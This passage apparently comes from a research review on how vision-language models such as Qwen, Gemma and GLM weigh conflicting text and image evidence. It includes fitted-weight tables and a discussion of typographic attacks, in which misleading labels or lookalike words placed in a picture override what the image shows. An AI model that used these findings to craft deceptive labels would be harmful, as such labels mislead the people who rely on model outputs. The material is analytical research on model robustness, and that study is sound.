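Barua and colleagues used 1,000 questions about scanned documents (DocVQA), 1,000 about everyday photographs (VQAv2) and 765 about real-world scenes (RealworldQA). The passages for the first two sets came from Deng and colleagues' study of typed text, and Gemini 3 Flash wrote the rest. The four models were Qwen2.5-VL 3B, Qwen3.5 4B, Gemma 3 4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash. Neither answer counted as correct, so the study measures which answer a model prefers, not how often it is wrong.

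The team blurred each image at five strengths and replaced 20% to 100% of the words in each passage with random ones. Including the undamaged versions, this gave 36 combinations per conflict. They fitted the weights only on combinations with at least one intact source, then predicted the preferences on new conflicts in which both sources were damaged. A rule that only memorised the effect of each blur level would do badly on this test.

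The table gives R-squared, which measures how much of the variation in the log-odds a rule accounts for, with 1 as a perfect score.

| Model | More confident source wins | Sum with equal weights | Sum with fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 0.609 | 0.717 | 0.852 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.452 | 0.477 | 0.800 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.472 | 0.504 | 0.692 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.592 | 0.625 | 0.860 |

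The fitted formula's R-squared is 0.22 to 0.35 higher than that of a rule that always follows the more confident source, which Barua and colleagues take as evidence that the models blend both sources. Part of that gap comes from the fitting, since the formula has two adjustable numbers and the rule has none. The sum with equal weights, which also has none, beats the rule by only 0.03 to 0.11, and on the real-world scenes its R-squared is slightly lower than the rule's for three of the four models. The equal-weight sum does beat the rule in every comparison on the second measure, which compares predicted and actual probabilities. The models probably do blend the sources, but a winner-takes-all rule with its own fitted weights would have been a fairer comparison, and Barua and colleagues did not test one.

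More elaborate rules fit the data almost no better. Letting the effect of the text depend on the strength of the image raised R-squared by at most 0.001. Estimating the prior's weight and adding a constant raised it by at most 0.017. The gain was mostly in Qwen3.5, whose prior had only about half to two thirds of the weight that Bayes' rule requires.

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* gives a reason for caution about saying that models "blend" text and picture. In its experiment, six models estimated the position of a marker on a ruled line from a picture of the line and a sentence that put the marker in a slightly different place. On average, each model gave the picture more weight as the picture became clearer, though by less than an ideal observer would. But between 39% and 78% of the answers copied the midpoint of the range given in the sentence. An average that looks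 like a compromise can therefore come from a model that copies the text on most trials and reads the picture on the rest. Barua and colleagues' two-answer questions have no halfway answer, so they can't reveal this switching as directly.

The log-odds also differ from what a user would see, because the team scored two prepared answers instead of letting the model write one. As a check, they let the models reason freely and then choose between the answers by letter, with the letters in both orders. They set aside the 20% to 25% of cases in which swapping the letters changed the choice. In the rest, the choice matched the sign of the log-odds 75% to 82% of the time, and more often when the preference was strong. A predicted 57% is therefore a rough guide to how often a model would follow the text.

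### Weights and evidence in each model

The table gives the text weight and then the image weight for each set of questions. The last three rows come from Barua and colleagues' check on larger models from the same families.

| Model | Documents | Everyday photographs | Real-world scenes | Text weight ÷ image weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 0.83, 0.78 | 0.86, 0.59 | 0.84, 0.59 | 1.06 to 1.45 |
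| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.54, 0.82 | 0.43, 0.76 | 0.48, 0.71 | 0.56 to 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.72, 0.75 | 0.70, 0.67 | 0.77, 0.61 | 0.96 to 1.27 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.60, 0.93 | 0.48, 0.77 | 0.46, 0.82 | 0.56 to 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.80, 0.82 | 0.70, 0.70 | 0.73, 0.71 | 0.97 to 1.03 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.61, 0.90 | 0.47, 0.81 | 0.54, 0.81 | 0.58 to 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.74, 0.86 | 0.60, 0.75 | 0.64, 0.71 | 0.80 to 0.90 |

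Only the smallest Qwen2.5-VL leaned towards text on all three sets, and part of that lean disappeared when the team fitted the weights to averages instead of single conflicts. Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.6V-Flash gave the image much more weight than the text on every set. The larger model leaned less towards text than the smaller one in the Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma families, but the bias hardly changed with size in Qwen3.5. The formula fitted the larger models about as well as the smaller ones, with an R-squared of 0.87 for Qwen2.5-VL 7B, 0.82 for Qwen3.5 9B and 0.76 for Gemma 3 12B.

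With undamaged sources, the text evidence was on average 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as the image evidence for each of the four small models on every set. The passage states the answer, whereas the model has to work it out from the image. Gemma 3 4B therefore often followed the text even though it weighted the two sources about equally.

The same distinction explains why one model can behave differently on different questions. Putting Qwen3.5 4B's average evidence and weights into the formula gives log-odds for the text answer of about 0.05 on documents, 0.2 on everyday photographs and 1.0 on real-world scenes, where the model has a 73% chance of giving the text answer. The bias favoured the image on all three sets. The gap in evidence changed most, with the text 1.4 times as strong as the image on documents and 2.9 times as strong on real-world scenes.

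Barua and colleagues also tested whether the weights depend on the kind of damage. They blacked out parts of the images and had a language model rewrite the passages to give less and less support, in one case by removing the name of a ski brand. Weights from the blurred and scrambled versions predicted the new preferences almost as well as weights fitted to the new versions, and the bias changed by less than 10% for every model and set. The weights are thus reasonably stable within a set of questions, but not across sets. Qwen2.5-VL 3B, for example, had a bias of 1.06 on documents and 1.45 on everyday photographs.

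Barua and colleagues present what Deng and colleagues called "blind faith in text" as largely the result of stronger text evidence. This seems right for the models they fitted, but those did not include LLaVA, the family that followed typed text most consistently. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that LLaVA had a neutral or text-leaning preference even after allowing for uncertainty. The two studies are harder to reconcile on Qwen2.5-VL, for which Zhang, Wang and colleagues found a strong preference for the picture, while Barua and colleagues found roughly equal weights or a lean towards text. This difference may be entirely due to the studies measuring bias on different scales and with different images.

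### From typed passages to words in the picture

Barua and colleagues supplied all their passages as typed text and did not deliberately put text inside any image, so there are no fitted weights for words in pictures. Applying the formula to a label word is therefore an inference. The assumption of independent sources is also less secure there, because the vision encoder mixes information from the word and the object before the backbone receives either.

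If the formula carries over, labels should cause more overrides when the object is hard to recognise. With the weights, prior and text evidence from the invented example, if a clear photograph of a clock supplied image evidence of −6, the chance that the model answers with the label word would be 8%. If a photograph of a distant airliner supplied image evidence of −1, the chance would be 89%.

In *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting*, labels misled a CLIP-type network less often on photographs that it had recognised confidently. In Wang and colleagues' study of 47 models, false text did more harm when the question was about an attribute, such as a facial expression, than when it was about an object.

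The formula also explains why lookalike names do so much harm. The strength of the image evidence depends on the two answers being compared. A photograph of a Siamese cat is strong evidence for "Siamese" over "truck" but weak evidence for "Siamese" over "Burmese", so a "Burmese" label has less image evidence to overcome than a "truck" label in the same lettering. This matches the 2024 results for GPT-4V, which lost far more accuracy to lookalike names than to random ones. It also matches the results for the network in the multi-image study, where labels succeeded more often when their vectors were closer to the picture's.

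A word that a model can barely read should supply little evidence. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, InstructBLIP was misled by large letters but not by small ones. A readable word should also supply little evidence if it is unrelated to the question. Lu and colleagues found that removing or changing a label's meaning restored most of the lost accuracy, while mild changes to its appearance did not.

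Other results are harder to explain with the formula. In tests by Teker and colleagues, rewording the instruction nearly doubled Qwen2-VL's accuracy at naming ink colours in the same pictures. The formula has no separate term for the instruction. A tester could measure the evidence again for each wording, but nobody has checked whether the weights would stay the same. In Hu's two-word pictures, the first word changed how often InternVL3.5 4B got the second one wrong, and the formula has no term for what came before.

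The prior is also largely untested, since Barua and colleagues did not vary it independently. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* came close to doing so with recoloured photographs, such as one of a purple banana. Asking about "the banana" instead of "the object" made six models slightly less likely to report the colour in the picture. In five of them, this shift towards the usual colour grew in relative terms as the team removed colour from the image, roughly as expected if the prior stayed fixed while the image evidence weakened. However, a Bayesian prediction built from each model's own prior failed a calibration check, so the team reported only the difference between the two questions.

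The twelve chat models in SCAM, the study by Westerhoff and colleagues, were almost always right on the clean pictures, yet they followed the notes at very different rates. Under the formula, these differences could come from the image evidence, the text evidence or the weights, and we can't tell which without measuring them. Equal accuracy doesn't mean equal image evidence, because log-odds of −2 and −8 both give the right answer nearly every time, but only −8 can withstand a strong label. The image evidence could be measured on the clean pictures, and the text evidence on a further version with the object painted out and the note left in place.

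Gemma 3 is the only family with both fitted weights and SCAM scores for two sizes. Its 12B model gives text less relative weight than the 4B model, so with equal evidence it should follow labels less often. On SCAM, it followed printed words as often as the 4B model and handwritten ones more often. The formula is consistent with this if the larger model gets more evidence from handwriting, or if weights for typed passages don't apply to words in a picture.
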